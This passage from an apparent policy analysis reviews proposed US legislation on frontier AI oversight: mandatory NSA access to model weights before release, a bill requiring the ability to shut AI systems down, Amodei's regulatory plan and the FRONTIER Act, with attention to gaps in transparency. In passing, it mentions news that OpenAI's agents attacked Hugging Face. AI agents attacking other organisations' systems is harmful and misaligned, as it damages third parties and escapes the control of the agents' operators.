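Warner also wants to replace the voluntary review with a mandatory one. The U.S. Senate's *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026), which he introduced in July as S.5061, would require developers to give the NSA access to a frontier model, including its weights, at least 21 days before release. A developer that refused would have a week after being notified to comply before facing fines of at least $100,000 a day.

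The bill would make several parts of the process public:

- A new board at NIST would work out how to decide which models count as dangerous. It would have to announce its meetings and keep minutes, and its members would publicly disclose their financial ties.
- NIST would keep a register of the frontier models on the market, and developers could confirm there that they had submitted a model for testing. That would show which models had gone through the review, something nobody outside can tell today.
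- Companies that run critical infrastructure could apply to try a model early in a government test environment. Access would depend on a formal process instead of developers' customer lists.
- Outside researchers could use the same environment. The NSA could limit what they publish only as far as necessary to protect classified or proprietary information.

The bill has a large loophole, because the commerce secretary could close board meetings to the public when they cover classified information, threats, software flaws, business secrets or anything else that FOIA exempts. An administration that wanted secrecy could use this to do most of the important work in private. The bill also does not specify whether the board must publish the tests or the threshold it develops.

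*From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026), an analysis by the law firm King & Spalding, points out other gaps in the bill. The government could not block a release or force a developer to fix problems the NSA found. The bill also does not specify what happens if the NSA needs more than 21 days, or how a developer could dispute its results. These problems would be familiar to anyone trying to follow the current framework, but Congress would at least have to settle them in public.

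The firm thought in July that the bill was unlikely to pass before this Congress ends. Unfinished bills expire in early January, so Warner will have to reintroduce it. He should have a better chance in a Senate that his party controls, but he would still need Trump's signature or enough votes to override a veto.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, after news that OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. The Office of Congressman Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) says the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan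 bill* (2026).

Faegre Drinker puts the penalties at up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order and up to $2 million a day for other violations. A company that used its kill switch would have to report to the homeland security secretary within 15 days.

These provisions would do little to reveal the framework. They would aid openness mainly by letting everyone read the conditions for an emergency order in advance. When Lutnick acted against Anthropic in June, he had to stretch an export law that Congress had not written for that purpose. The bill would not necessarily stop BIS from doing that again, and the report it provides for would go to the secretary, not the public.

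Lieu will be in a stronger position to push the bill. House Democrats have chosen him to chair their caucus, and he wants Congress to pass it before the end of the year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). It had not become law by early December. With only weeks left and Republicans still in charge, it is more likely to need reintroducing in January than to pass this year.

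### Amodei's plan and other proposals

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a much more ambitious law in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). The law would include mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and audits, and independent evaluators working inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. The government could also block risky training, and a developer might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

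Anthropic's earlier proposals mostly concern what companies must do and reveal. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook* describes proposals that would have developers publish a safety framework, release a risk report at least every six months, and hire an evaluator with no financial ties to them. A rating system would discourage developers from picking the most lenient evaluator. If Congress adopted these ideas, outsiders would know far more about each model, but they would still need a separate rule requiring officials to explain their own decisions.

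Amodei's plan is an outline rather than a bill. Anthropic has started to follow parts of it voluntarily and already works with embedded evaluators. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that the plan was poorly received outside the company. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called it "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to protect themselves. Critics of the secret framework make the same accusation. Publishing the rules would partly address this, because competitors could then see and challenge any that favour Anthropic.

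Some of the alternatives could make less information public. In July, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the text of *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), under which licensed private organisations would assess the largest developers' safety policies. The bill would also override state laws on transparency, outside audits and incident reports, including California's SB 53. A commentary on the bill, *Congress moves at tech pace*, warns that if a court struck down the federal transparency rules, the ban on state rules could survive, leaving the public without the disclosures required by either.

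Leading AI companies have suggested a self-regulatory body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that oversees American stockbrokers, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has reportedly discussed the idea with them. FOIA does not cover FINRA. Unless Congress wrote disclosure duties into the law creating a similar body for AI, a group like Protect Democracy could not file the kind of request that started this case.
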